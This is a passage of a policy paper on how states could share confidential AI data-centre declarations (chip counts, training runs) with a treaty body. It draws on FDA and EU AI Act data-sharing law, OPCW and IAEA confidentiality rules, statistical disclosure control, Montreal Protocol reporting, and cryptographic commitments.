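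Agencies set out the details in agreements. In its agreement with the United Kingdom's Veterinary Medicines Directorate, the FDA records that the commissioner has certified the directorate and that the FDA may, at its discretion, provide trade secrets when the directorate asks. The FDA uses the same wording in its agreement with DGAV, Portugal's food and veterinary authority. Both agreements cite the 2012 power and could not replace it. If Congress repealed that power, the FDA could not keep sharing trade secrets under the agreements alone. The tax agency's agreement with immigration enforcement ran into the same limit.

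A discretionary power to share data suits drug regulators because they usually want help with a particular product or factory. It is a poor basis for declarations, which other states need on time and in full. The power also covers sharing only with foreign governments, so sharing with a treaty body would require a law that named that body.

The certificate is still worth copying. "Authority" means that the recipient has the right rules, and "demonstrated ability" means that it has shown they work. A new treaty body would have no track record, but it could let outside experts test its systems before it received any firm-level data.

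### The firm's consent

A government could ask a company for permission to send its report abroad. Consent would be useful for a trial before a treaty takes effect. It could also let an operator clear up an inspector's doubt by sharing a document that the statute does not cover.

Consent cannot be the only legal basis for a declaration system, because operators with undeclared chips are the most likely to refuse. An operator also cannot consent on behalf of its tenants or the state.

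The government could make consent a condition of a permit or an export licence. Few companies would then refuse, but their consent would be voluntary only in form, so it would be more honest for the legislature to impose the duty openly. The nuclear statute has a better solution for inspections. An owner may refuse entry "for any reason or no reason", and the government can then ask a judge for a warrant. The application must show either specific evidence of a false or incomplete report or a neutral plan for selecting sites.

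### Europe: a power in one law, silence in the other

The EU has no law on sending chip declarations to a treaty body. Two of its laws protect related data, but they treat foreign recipients very differently.

The EU AI Act's *Article 78* requires the authorities that apply the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. It has applied since 2 August 2025, according to *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. Paragraph 5 of Article 78 lets the Commission and the member states exchange confidential information with regulators in countries outside the EU. The exchange must be necessary and comply with the relevant international and trade agreements, and the parties must have an arrangement that guarantees "an adequate level of confidentiality".

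This permits sharing but does not require it, and on a natural reading it does not cover sharing with a treaty body, because the recipient must be a regulatory authority of a non-EU country even if the arrangement is multilateral. EU drafters have explicitly included international organisations elsewhere. In a 2019 negotiating draft of the EU's market surveillance law, the Council of the EU provided for agreements that covered them, on condition of reciprocity and matching confidentiality rules.

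Article 78 also applies only to information that authorities obtain under the AI Act. That information can include how much computation a developer used to train a large model, but not how many chips a given data centre holds. Authorities must delete the data once they no longer need it for its original purpose, so it may be gone if a treaty body wants to check a training run years later.

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act but left Article 78 unchanged. The amending text (Council of the EU, 2026) gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, new powers to investigate certain AI systems. Information collected with these powers "shall be used only for the purpose of this Regulation". Checking whether a state has complied with a treaty would be a different purpose, so the AI Office could not easily send its findings to a treaty body.

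The EU's data centre regulation gives even less support, since its Article 5 names no recipient outside the EU. The European Commission allowed one further use, European statistics, but only with aggregated data. That makes it difficult to argue that the article implicitly permits transfers of data on individual sites.

A government could still argue that a figure remains confidential when it is sent to a body with an equally strict duty of secrecy. Article 78(5) of the AI Act weakens this argument, since it would hardly be necessary if a duty of confidentiality already allowed such transfers.

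The legal basis would depend largely on whether the EU itself joined the treaty. International agreements that the EU concludes take precedence over its ordinary legislation, so a clear treaty duty to declare individual data centres would override Article 5. If only the member states joined, Article 5 would continue to bind them. Nuclear safeguards offer a model for joint membership, because Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, is itself a party to the IAEA safeguards agreements that cover its members.

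A member state that joined the treaty alone could pass its own law requiring operators to report the figures again for the treaty. The Census Bureau similarly advised the Federal Trade Commission to send companies its own form. The extra paperwork would be modest, but it would be simpler for the EU to amend Article 5 to name the treaty body.

### A model transfer clause

The clause below requires the basic declaration to be sent and gives a limited power to send more. It is meant for a registry law that already prohibits disclosure in general.

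> (1) By each date the treaty sets, the national authority shall send the treaty body the entries in List A for every facility above the treaty's threshold.
>
> (2) The authority may send the treaty body further entries about a named facility if the treaty body has explained in writing which obligation it is checking and why the entries it holds are not enough.
>
> (3) The authority shall send no firm-level data until its head has personally certified that the treaty body has a legal duty to protect the data and working systems to do so. The head shall review the certificate every two years and after any serious leak.
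>
> (4) The authority shall send data only on terms that limit their use to verifying the treaty. The terms shall forbid the treaty body from passing an entry to another state unless the entry is in List B and that state has accepted the same limits.
>
> (5) The authority may withhold a fact that would reveal classified information or military operations. It shall tell the treaty body that it has withheld something, and shall still count the chips concerned in the national total.
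>
> (6) If an entry identifies a company, the authority shall tell that company what data it sends and at what classification level. Before a transfer under paragraph (2), the company has ten working days to object and may ask a court to review the decision, unless a judge finds that a warning would defeat the check.
>
> (7) This section authorises transfers that meet its terms, despite any other duty of secrecy. Nobody may send firm-level data abroad in any other way without the written consent of every company that the data identify. A transfer does not make data public.
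>
> (8) The authority shall protect firm-level data that it receives in confidence from the treaty body or another state as if a domestic company had reported them.

Paragraph (1) takes its "shall" from the chemical statute, so that ministers have no discretion to skip a declaration. It uses a list so that companies don't have to work out from a treaty what the government will send. List A might contain the owner, the operator, the chip models and the counts. Network layout and tenants are more sensitive, and inspectors need them less often, so the government could withhold them unless paragraph (2) applies. Like the FDA's power, paragraph (2) requires a particular reason for each transfer.

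The certificate requirement in paragraph (3) could put a state in breach of the treaty, because its own law could forbid a declaration the treaty requires. A government could also refuse to certify to escape verification. The treaty should therefore allow a state to delay its declaration on this ground, but require it to give written reasons and specify what it must send in the meantime, such as national totals.

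Paragraph (4) binds the sender because a national law cannot reliably bind an international organisation, which normally has immunity from national courts. If the treaty body will not accept the terms, the data cannot be sent. The treaty should contain the same terms, so that a refusal does not block transfers after ratification. List B could be empty at first, leaving other states to rely on the treaty body's findings.

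Paragraph (5) narrows the nuclear exclusion so that it covers particular facts rather than whole sites. A dishonest government could still abuse the exclusion, but the treaty body would know that information was missing and could ask why one state withheld far more than others.

An operator cannot block its basic declaration under paragraph (6), for the same reason that consent cannot be the system's legal basis. It can contest the further transfers, over which officials have discretion. Tenants and chip owners have the same rights if an entry identifies them. The notice period is ten days, rather than the 30 in the chemical statute, because an operator could move chips while an objection was pending. If ten days is too long, a judge can allow the transfer without notice.

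Paragraph (7) provides the legal authority that the Trade Secrets Act requires. It also prevents the wider sharing that a general national-interest exception would allow, so an official who wanted to send chip counts to an ally outside the treaty would need the companies' consent or a new law. Its last sentence is meant to stop a requester from arguing that the government gave up the data's confidentiality at home by sending it abroad.

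Paragraph (8) covers data the authority receives from abroad, because other states will ask how it protects what it learns about their companies. The FDA's law has a similar rule for certain drug information that foreign agencies share voluntarily and in confidence. Its special protection lasts 36 months unless the agreement sets another period. That might be long enough for a chip count, but the address of a small data centre stays sensitive for as long as the site is in use. In the United States, the paragraph would also have to cite Exemption 3, as the FDA's law does.

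## Handling rules at the receiving body: the OPCW and the IAEA

Once a declaration reaches an international organisation, its confidentiality depends mainly on the treaty and the organisation's own rules. Two organisations have long experience with declarations about private industry. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Both have strict rules against leaks to the public and to competing companies, but the OPCW gives each state party the others' declarations, while the IAEA does not share what it learns about one state with the rest.

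### A chemical plant's declaration arrives in The Hague

Suppose a company makes a few hundred tonnes a year of a Schedule 2 chemical, which has ordinary industrial uses but could also help someone make a weapon. The company reports its output to its national authority, which includes the plant in the country's annual declaration to the OPCW. The Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, usually called the Confidentiality Annex, sets the basic rules for how the OPCW handles that information.

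Under the Annex, the OPCW may require only the minimum information it needs to do its work efficiently and on time, and its agreements with states must describe that information as precisely as possible. The state that supplies the information decides what is confidential, and OPCW staff must respect its decision. The Director-General, who heads the staff, can also classify as confidential any information whose disclosure could reasonably be expected to harm that state or the running of the Convention. A company has no formal say, so it has to persuade its government to ask for confidentiality.

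OPCW (2017), a revised Policy on Confidentiality, gives the detailed rules and sets three classification levels. The state that sends the information chooses its level. If a document looks confidential but has no label, the Director-General gives it a provisional level and promptly asks the state to confirm or change it. A clerk who forgets the label therefore does not expose the plant's figures, whereas the same mistake could expose them under the American rule for confidential comments on the chip export controls.

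A guide for national authorities, OPCW (2008), describes how states delivered such documents at the time. An accredited representative made an appointment and took the declaration to OPCW headquarters, where two staff members checked the representative's identity card. The representative received a signed receipt. The guide asked states not to use post, couriers, e-mail or ordinary fax, because the OPCW could not guarantee that nobody had read the document on the way. The 2017 policy also allows secure e-mail and file transfer, and leaves the technical details to the Director-General.

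As far as effective verification allows, staff then store the plant's data under a code, so that a file does not directly show which plant it concerns. They may read only what their own tasks require, which the OPCW calls the need-to-know principle. A written description of each job specifies the holder's access to confidential information, and seniority alone does not entitle anyone to see a file. The OPCW must notify the plant's government at least 30 days before it clears an employee to see confidential information about that country. It records who opened each file and when. An internal audit office, separate from the staff who run the confidentiality system, checks how the system works, and the Director-General reports on it to the states parties every year.

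Employees also sign personal secrecy agreements, which cover their time at the OPCW and the five years after they leave. The OPCW annex separately forbids them to reveal confidential information to unauthorised people after they leave, with no end date. After five years, a former inspector must still keep the information confidential under the Convention, but the personal agreement no longer applies.

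Diplomats negotiating a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention borrowed much of this system and tightened it. *Article IV* (Pearson and Sims, 2000) reproduces the draft. It set no time limit on the personal agreements and required the organisation to keep its access records for ten years. A government could have refused to let a particular employee see its data, whereas the OPCW only has to notify the government. The draft also barred the new organisation from handling any confidential data until the states parties had approved its rules. States never adopted the protocol, but a compute treaty should copy that last provision, because a new treaty body might otherwise receive the first chip counts before it had approved rules for protecting them.

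### The three levels

Officials choose a level by considering how much damage disclosure could do and how much advantage it could give someone else. The table summarises the policy's criteria, examples and handling rules.

| | OPCW Restricted | OPCW Protected | OPCW Highly Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a leak on the Convention, a state, a company or a citizen | Would be prejudicial | May cause substantial damage | Would cause serious damage |
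| Typical contents | General reports on verification; routine confidential letters; less sensitive internal papers | Unpublished technical information on products and processes; inspection plans and reports | Process diagrams; site plans and photographs; samples; lists of customers with the amounts each bought |
| Staff access | Need to know; the OPCW logs each access | The same, with an explicit link to the person's duties | The same, with written permission case by case |
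| Copying | As few copies as possible, all marked | The same, with a record of every copy sent to a state | Numbered copies, normally with the consent of a second, senior employee |

The policy gives declarations as an example at all three levels because the state chooses the level, so two states could put the same facts about similar plants at different levels. The Annex calls for uniform criteria, but officials in different countries can easily disagree about whether damage would be "substantial" or "serious". A government worried about disclosure has a strong incentive to choose the highest level, even though this slows verification by requiring written permission for each reader. A compute treaty could largely avoid the problem by fixing a level for each data field in advance.

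OPCW staff must classify a report at least as high as the most sensitive document they used to write it, and higher if the combined information reveals more than the separate pieces do. This rule would matter for chip registry data, because a table of every developer's holdings would be far more useful to a competitor than any single entry.

A classification lasts indefinitely unless the state gives an end date when it supplies the information. Senior staff, or a state that has received a document, can ask for a lower level if their work requires it. But the OPCW needs a state's written consent to lower or remove the classification of anything that state supplied. It also needs a state's written consent to declassify its own reports if they refer to that state in a way that influenced the original classification.

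Even declassified information is not automatically public. The OPCW policy defines "release" as any disclosure beyond the organisation and the governments of its states parties, so sharing information with a government outside the Convention counts as release. The Director-General can publish general information that does not concern a particular state, and unclassified information about a state if that state agrees. Confidential information about a state can go to an outside body, such as the UN Security Council, if that state consents. Otherwise the states parties must decide, either in their full conference or in the smaller Executive Council. Even then, the Director-General must seek the state's written consent, but the state may not withhold consent to escape its obligations.

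### What inspectors may take away

OPCW inspectors at a chemical plant may need to see a process diagram or a list of customers. These documents can stay locked up at the plant, where the inspectors read them, so they never enter the OPCW's files in The Hague. The inspection report may contain only facts relevant to compliance. If inspectors learn confidential information and have not been told its classification level, they must treat it as Highly Protected.

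Inspectors who notice confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons must not write it down or share it, even with the rest of their team. The policy also covers dust, because traces on clothing or instruments could reveal what a plant makes. The state can ask inspectors to change their clothes or clean their equipment, and as a last resort to leave the equipment behind. In a data centre, the equivalent risk would come from phones, laptops and measuring devices that store data.

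Under the policy, a state may not use these protections to conceal non-compliance, and it must still demonstrate that it is complying. It can dispute whether a fact is relevant, but if inspectors still consider it relevant after full consultation, the state may not object to their including it in their preliminary findings. Similarly, a compute treaty might let a developer keep its training code secret, but not the fact that it had trained a model above the treaty's limit.

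### Every state party can read the declarations

Classifying the plant's declaration as "Highly Protected" affects how carefully people handle it, but does not keep it from rival governments. The Annex requires the OPCW to routinely give states parties the information they need to be sure that the others are complying, including the initial and annual declarations. The Convention specifies which information the OPCW sends automatically and which a state has to request. Under OPCW policy, states parties have an unconditional need to know this information, and the same rule applies at all three classification levels. OPCW staff need no special approval to send the copies, and the declaring state cannot stop them.

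A state that receives a declaration may use it only in connection with its rights and duties under the Convention. It must protect the document at least as well as its own secrets of comparable sensitivity, and explain how it does so if asked. But OPCW inspectors do not visit foreign ministries to check how they store declarations. The Convention has 193 states parties, and the security of the plant's figures depends on the least careful of those that hold a copy.

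States accepted this risk so that they could check each other's declarations. If a government knows from its own intelligence about a plant that its neighbour has not declared, it can spot the omission and ask for an explanation or an inspection.

### How the IAEA keeps one state's data from the others

The IAEA's model agreement for states without nuclear weapons (INFCIRC/153) has the opposite rule. The agency may not publish what it learns under the agreement or pass it to "any State, organization or person". It may share specific information with its Board of Governors and with employees who need it for their work, but only as far as its verification duties require. The Board has 35 member governments, so a rival state with a seat could still see some details. Other states mostly have to rely on the agency's conclusions.

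Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's Board can publish summaries of the nuclear material under safeguards (the agency's term for its verification measures) only if the states concerned agree. Rules from the 1960s let the Board publish summarised lists of the items under safeguards without that agreement. Those older rules appear in *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), part of the NPT Briefing Book, a collection of texts related to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

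If a state considers part of a plant's design particularly sensitive, IAEA staff can examine the drawings in that state instead of receiving them in Vienna, as long as the drawings stay available for another look. In the United States, companies can request this arrangement from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants. If the NRC grants the request, it chooses where the IAEA can examine the information. A company that has asked the NRC to withhold a document from the public must make a separate, specific request to keep it from being sent to the IAEA. A registry law would also need to treat these two requests separately, because officials may have good reason to send an inspector something that they would refuse to a journalist.

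The Additional Protocol requires states to give the agency more information, including a description of every building on a nuclear site and a map. By June 2025 it was in force for 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). In exchange, Article 15 obliges the agency to maintain "a stringent regime" against disclosure of commercial, technological and industrial secrets. The regime must include principles for handling information, conditions of employment for staff, and procedures for leaks, and the Board must approve it and review it periodically. The Protocol does not contain classification levels or rules for downgrading, so a company could not learn from it how the agency would label the company's figures.

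Under Article 7, a state can ask for "managed access", meaning limits on what inspectors see, to protect commercially sensitive information. The limits must not prevent the work inspectors need to do to give credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The IAEA and the OPCW thus have similar rules on secrecy and violations, although their rules on other governments differ.

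The Protocol also shows how a treaty body can compare two states' records without circulating either. A state that exports certain nuclear equipment reports its shipments to the IAEA every quarter, including where the buyer will use the equipment. The agency can then ask the importing state to confirm the information. The United States could report chips sent to Malaysia in the same way, and Malaysia could confirm their arrival, without any third country learning of the sale. Malaysia would presumably have to see the size and destination of each shipment to confirm it, which would give it part of the information it requested from Washington in 2026.

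The IAEA's secrecy weakens when the agency doubts that a state is complying. For example, its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2026/8)* (2026) went to the Board and, in parallel, to the UN Security Council on 27 February 2026. The Board lifted the restriction on the report on 4 March, according to a note on the front of the public copy. A later report on Iran was confidential when the agency sent it to member states, but Reuters had seen it by 4 June, according to Dawn's *IAEA report calls on Iran to fully cooperate, let inspections resume* (2026). A company therefore cannot assume that the agency's rule will keep its figures secret if its government comes under suspicion.

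### The cost of each model in mutual confidence

The OPCW's approach makes it easier for governments to trust the list of declared plants, because they can check it themselves. It also makes them more careful about what they declare, because any field added to the declaration becomes available to every state party. Companies and defence ministries therefore have a strong reason to resist new fields. A compute treaty with the same rule could end up with declarations that contain too little information to be worth checking.

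Under the IAEA's approach, a state can tell inspectors more because its rivals will not see the information, but the rivals then have to trust the inspectors. Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, compared the two systems while diplomats were still negotiating the chemical treaty. He found that the IAEA had protected secrets well, with few and minor cases of alleged staff misconduct. He worried that too much secrecy would hide information people need to believe that a treaty works.

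*International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say* (McIntosh and Burr, April 2015) reported that the IAEA published little about its own work. Its annual report on how it had applied safeguards was not public. In 1996 its Board had decided to open most Board documents after two years, but it never published that decision and had released very few documents since. The critic Henry Sokolski recalled an unpublished report on how often the surveillance cameras in one country had been out of order. Without seeing such a report, outsiders cannot judge how much confidence to place in the agency's conclusion about that country. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, wrote that the debate over improving safeguards showed a distrust of the agency's staff triggered by a perceived lack of transparency.

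Much of this secrecy covered minutes, policy papers and the IAEA's own performance rather than anyone's trade secrets. Some of it did not work, because historians could read Board records in the US National Archives that the agency kept closed in Vienna. Agency staff admitted in a 1996 paper that nobody had ever defined its two labels, "RESTRICTED Distr." and "For official use only", and that member states probably differed in how strictly they applied them. The OPCW's levels are better in this respect, because states and companies can read the published definition of each one.

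A compute treaty body could therefore keep firm-level data as confidential as the IAEA does and still publish information about its own work. It could report how many sites it had visited, what share of randomly sampled declared chips its inspectors had found, and how often its monitoring equipment had failed. If the figures covered enough sites, competitors could not use them to work out what any one company owns. Other states would have some basis for judging the body's conclusions, which they cannot check themselves.

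### The sample record under each model

No treaty body has yet classified information about a data centre, so the levels below are a proposal. They come from applying the OPCW's criteria to the hypothetical 100-megawatt site, using the most similar chemical information as a guide. The "IAEA model" column assumes that the Board sees an entry only when staff need its help to settle a dispute.

| Field | Proposed level | Who sees it under the OPCW model | Who sees it under the IAEA model |
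|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | None, if already public | All states parties | Staff responsible for the country |
| Owner | Restricted | All states parties | Staff responsible for the country |
| Location | Restricted above 10 megawatts, Protected below | All states parties | Staff responsible for the country, inspectors |
| Chip models and counts | Protected | All states parties | Staff responsible for the country, inspectors, the Board in a dispute |
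| Power capacity | Protected if exact, Restricted if rounded | All states parties | Staff responsible for the country, inspectors |
| Network layout | Highly Protected | Inspectors, at the site | Inspectors, at the site |
| Tenants | Highly Protected | Inspectors, at the site | Inspectors, at the site |
| Large training runs | Highly Protected for two years, then Protected | All states parties if the treaty puts them in the declaration; otherwise a few staff | Staff who check the training limit, the Board in a dispute |

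Chip counts resemble the quantity of a chemical that a plant produces, which the United States marks as "protected". A wiring plan resembles a process diagram, and a list of tenants with the share each rents is almost the same as the list of customers and quantities in the OPCW's examples. The wiring plan and tenant list can stay at the site, where an inspector can consult them.

Power needs more care because a reader can work out the chip count from it. If the treaty body rounded the figure to the nearest 50 megawatts, a reader would know only that the site's equipment used between 75 and 125 megawatts, enough for about 43,000 to 72,000 chips. That range is only slightly narrower than the one satellite images allow, so a rounded figure can have a lower confidentiality level than the chip count, but an exact figure needs at least the same level.

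Under the OPCW model, a field's confidentiality level matters less than whether the treaty puts it in the declaration or only lets inspectors consult it on site. Anything in the declaration can reach all states parties, while information consulted only on site stays with the inspectors. Data on large training runs is the hardest to place because it is the most important to the treaty and also what developers most want to keep secret.

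The model transfer clause did not specify the contents of List B, the entries that the treaty body may pass to other states. The OPCW's approach would put nearly the whole basic declaration on that list, and the IAEA's would leave it empty. A better list would contain the operator, owner, address and rounded power of each site above 10 megawatts. A capable intelligence service can find most of this anyway, so sharing it would do companies little harm. Governments could still compare the declared sites with their own satellite images and ask about any sites missing from the list. The exact chip counts and the addresses of small sites would stay with the treaty body's staff.

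This compromise is weakest for small sites, where satellites are least useful and computing would be easiest to hide. Governments would have to trust the treaty body's word about these sites, but they may prefer that to giving every state party a list that thieves could use.

### Where data centres differ from chemical plants

Some of the OPCW's protections would be weaker for compute data, because a handful of companies own most AI chips. The chemical industry has many companies, few of which matter much to the balance of power between states. Storing data under a code hides a chemical plant among many similar ones, but it would not hide a site with 570,000 chips, since there are few such sites and outsiders know who runs most of them. Need-to-know rules would also achieve less. An official responsible for the United States would need to see the chip counts of many of the world's leading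 developers, and could compile the most valuable table in the industry from files they were authorized to open.

A few companies employ many of the people who understand large clusters. A treaty body would have to hire some of them, and they might later return to the industry. A five-year confidentiality clause would probably protect a chip count for long enough, but perhaps not an unusual way of connecting chips. The body could keep recent employees of one developer away from its competitors' files, though this might be hard with so few experts to choose from.

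A foreign government would also learn a good deal about another state's strength from a developer's chip count and training dates, whereas it learns little from a chemical plant's annual output. States that accepted routine circulation of chemical declarations may therefore reasonably refuse it for registry entries. The risk is easy to exaggerate for the largest sites, where a declaration would mainly replace a rough estimate with an exact figure.

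Unlike a rented data centre, a chemical plant seldom holds another company's secrets. Suppose an American developer rents chips in Malaysia. Malaysia would declare the site, and under the OPCW's rules it would choose the classification and could later agree to lower it. The developer's own government might have no say. The draft bioweapons protocol had a better rule on release. Pearson and Sims show that it required the consent of both the state that supplied the information and the state to which it referred. A compute treaty could apply this rule to tenants by requiring both the host state and the tenant's home state to consent before anyone downgrades or releases an entry about the tenant.

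Finally, information about chips goes out of date quickly, and the existing reporting systems are slow. Under the Additional Protocol, states update most of their information by 15 May each year for the previous calendar year, as operators do in the EU's data centre database. On that timetable, a data centre that opened in January 2027 might not appear in a declaration until May 2028, by which time it could have completed a forbidden training run. A compute treaty would need updates within weeks of a large change, and a secure electronic channel would suit such frequent updates better than appointments in room B.12.

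Confidentiality should expire sooner than it does at the OPCW. The OPCW lets a state set an end date, but the default is no end date, so old figures stay classified unless somebody acts. A compute treaty or a national registry law could instead make confidentiality expire by default for chip counts and training runs. Three years would be reasonable for a chip count if the operator has since replaced the chips. If the same chips are still running, the old count still describes the site and should stay confidential. The treaty body should keep records after their confidentiality expires, because an inspector may need an old count to show that a newer one is false.

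## Sending less: totals, codes and sealed declarations

Classification levels protect only the data that a treaty body already holds. A state can also limit the damage from a leak by sending less data. It can send totals that combine several companies, or replace site names with codes and keep the detailed records at the site. It can also send a sealed declaration, which uses cryptography to commit the state to a record's contents without revealing them. Each method reduces what inspectors can check.

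### Totals that give a company away

Suppose a country has five operators of AI data centres:

| Operator | Region | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| A | North | 620,000 |
| B | North | 210,000 |
| C | South | 90,000 |
| D | South | 50,000 |
| E | North | 30,000 |

The national authority wants to release the national total of 1,000,000 chips and the regional totals of 860,000 for the north and 140,000 for the south. These figures don't include company names, but operator B can learn something about operator A by subtracting its own count from any total that includes B's chips.

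Statistical offices face the same problem when they publish figures for industries with a few large firms. Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2025), in *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control*, recommend a test called the p% rule. A total is unsafe if what remains after removing the two largest holders is less than p% of the largest holder's figure:

unsafe if total − largest − second largest < (p ÷ 100) × largest

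The test assumes that the second-largest holder is the one doing the subtraction, because it can make the closest estimate of a rival's figure. When B subtracts its own chips, it is left with A's chips plus those of the smaller operators. The fewer chips the smaller operators hold, the closer B gets to the truth. With p set at 10, the three totals come out like this:

| Total | Chips | Left after the two largest | Minimum needed | Result |
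|---|---|---|---|---|
| National | 1,000,000 | 170,000 | 62,000 | Safe |
| North | 860,000 | 30,000 | 62,000 | Unsafe |
| South | 140,000 | 0 | 9,000 | Unsafe |

From the national total, B would estimate A's count at 790,000, which is 27% too high. From the northern total it would get 650,000, less than 5% too high. In the south, C and D are the only operators, so each can work out the other's exact count.

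If the authority released only one regional total, anyone could subtract it from the national total to get the other. For example, C and D might both agree to let the authority publish the southern total, but that would also reveal the northern total without A's consent. The authority has to withhold either both regional totals or the national total, which a treaty body needs most.

The northern total would pass simpler tests. The EU's data centre database publishes an average only if a group has at least three sites, and the north has three operators. Some statistical agencies add a second test and withhold a total if one company accounts for more than a set share, such as 90%. A has only 72% of the northern chips, so the total would pass that test too. Hundepool and colleagues consider this pair of tests inadequate because it doesn't account for what the second-largest company knows.

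The authority must also treat companies under common ownership as one. If B owned C and D, the group would hold 350,000 chips. Only E's 30,000 would then remain outside the two largest holders, and the national total would fail the test.

The basic rule assumes that B knows very little about the smaller operators, which is doubtful for AI chips because analysts publish estimates of them. Hundepool and colleagues describe an extended rule for this situation. If B can estimate the smaller operators' combined 170,000 chips to within 25%, its error is at most 42,500 chips and it can estimate A's count to within 7%, so the national total is unsafe under a 10% standard. The total would be safe only if B's estimate could be off by more than about 36%. Epoch AI's power estimates for single sites are usually within a factor of 1.4, so a competitor that studied satellite images might get close to that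 accuracy.

Hundepool and colleagues call it essential to keep the value of p secret. If B knew that p was 10, it could infer from the release of the national total that the smaller operators together held at least a tenth as many chips as A. B could then lower its upper limit for A's holdings from 790,000 chips to about 718,000.

Withholding a figure does not always hide it, either. Hundepool and colleagues give the example of a table with three rows and two columns in which the agency has published the totals and the bottom row but withheld the other four figures. Readers can work out from the published figures that the withheld ones add up to 7 and 3 across the rows, and to 6 and 4 down the columns. The top-left figure must therefore be between 3 and 6, because its column adds up to 6 and the figure below it is at most 3. A chip table by region and manufacturer would have the same weakness.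 Totals from different years can also reveal a company's purchases. If the national total rises by 100,000 in a year when only A opened a new site, the increase is A's purchase.

These tests matter most for figures that the public or other states will see. If the treaty body itself receives only totals, companies are much safer, but inspectors lose the site list from which they would draw a sample. They could still add up the national totals and compare the result with the output of the few companies that make AI chips, which might show that chips were missing but not where they were. Small errors would also matter, because one per cent of the example country's chips is 10,000, and that many H100s could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in little more than a day.

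### National totals under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, relies mainly on national totals. Each party reports how much of every controlled substance it produced, imported and exported. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision I/11*, a state can declare its figures confidential. The Secretariat, which collects the data, must then combine those figures with other states' in its reports so that readers cannot identify them. It also publishes a world total for each substance. Other governments can apply in writing to see the confidential figures if they promise to keep them secret.

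The decision has no special rule for countries with few producers. If a country has only one producer of a substance, the national figure is that company's figure, and only the state's claim of confidentiality protects it. Some world totals can also reveal a state's output. The Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026) puts 2024 production of methyl chloroform at 46,781 tonnes, from three states. Each of the three can subtract its own output to learn what the other two made together. If one of those made very little, the result is close to the other's output. The p% rule would flag such a total, but a rule that required at least three producers would not.

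The Protocol's limits give companies some protection because they apply to groups of substances. The Secretariat multiplies the amount of each substance by a measure of the harm it does and adds up the results, so a group figure need not reveal how much of any one substance a country made. This does not work when a group contains only one substance, such as carbon tetrachloride. A compute treaty could similarly require a single total for all chips, measured in H100-equivalents, which would hide how many chips came from each manufacturer. Inspectors would still need the models and counts when they visited a site.

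The Secretariat can also compare what exporters and importers report. In May 2026 it sent combined export figures for 2024 to the 161 states that exporters had named as destinations. States reported 642,927 tonnes of exports for 2024 but only 607,251 tonnes of imports, a gap of about 5.5%. Some of the gap may be harmless, since a shipment can leave in December and arrive in January. But if a million chips were traded, the same gap would be 55,000 chips, almost enough to fill the imaginary 100-megawatt data centre.

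National totals are also hard to check when a state changes them. Five states first reported 2024 consumption above their limits, then sent corrected figures within them. Mozambique lowered its figure by 45%, to just under its limit. Eritrea's first figure was 17 tonnes of CO₂-equivalent above its limit, and its corrected figure was 4 tonnes below. The corrections may well be right, but the totals alone are not enough to confirm them. A treaty body with only national chip counts would have the same difficulty.

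### Site codes and records that stay at the site

Some refrigerant factories produce HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, as a by-product, and the Montreal Protocol does require states to report how much each of these factories emits. The form in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/12* asks for a "facility name or identifier", so a state can enter a code instead of a name. The other figures, for how much HFC-23 the factory generated, stored or destroyed, are optional. They could help a competitor estimate the factory's main output.

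A data centre declaration could likewise list "Site 14: 57,000 chips", while the national authority kept the key matching codes to names. The treaty body could still add up the chips across sites and choose sites to inspect, but it could not compare the declaration with satellite images or building permits, or notice that a known building was missing. As with the OPCW's coded files, codes would not disguise the largest sites, so they are mainly useful for small ones.

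The authority would have to decide how long each site keeps its code. If codes changed every year, inspectors could not see that a site had doubled in size, but a permanent code would let one inspection or leak identify the site in every past and future declaration.

A dishonest state could also exploit codes. If inspectors chose Site 14, officials could take them to any building with 57,000 chips. The treaty body therefore needs proof that the state matched codes to buildings before learning which sites inspectors would choose.

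Detailed records can also stay at the data centre, as the wiring plan and tenant list would under the classification levels proposed earlier. An operator could keep its lists of chip serial numbers there and send the treaty body only the count.

But operators could alter the records between the announcement of an inspection and the inspectors' arrival. And if inspectors cannot take the lists away, they cannot compare one site's list with another's. Suppose an operator has secretly moved 5,000 chips out of Site 15. Before the inspectors arrive there, it fills the gap with 5,000 chips from Site 14, which they have already visited. Comparing the two sites' serial numbers would reveal the duplicates, but an inspector who saw each list only on site would probably miss them.

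### Sealing a chip count

Cryptography can prevent a state from changing a record that nobody else has seen. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single digit produces a completely different one. With a good function, nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the text or find two texts with the same hash. A state can therefore hand over the hash now and the text years later, and the recipient can check that they match. Cryptographers call this a commitment, because it hides the text and binds the sender to it.

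A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences suggested in 2005 that cryptography could help states that were reluctant to disclose their nuclear weapons and materials. Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, looked for a way to get such states to commit to an inventory early. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019) gave a fuller design in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, using North Korea as the example. The United States wanted a complete list of nuclear sites at the start of negotiations, but North Korea feared that the list would help the United States plan an attack if the talks failed. With a sealed declaration, North Korea could commit to the whole list by handing over a 256-bit hash on a piece of paper, then reveal the sites one by one.

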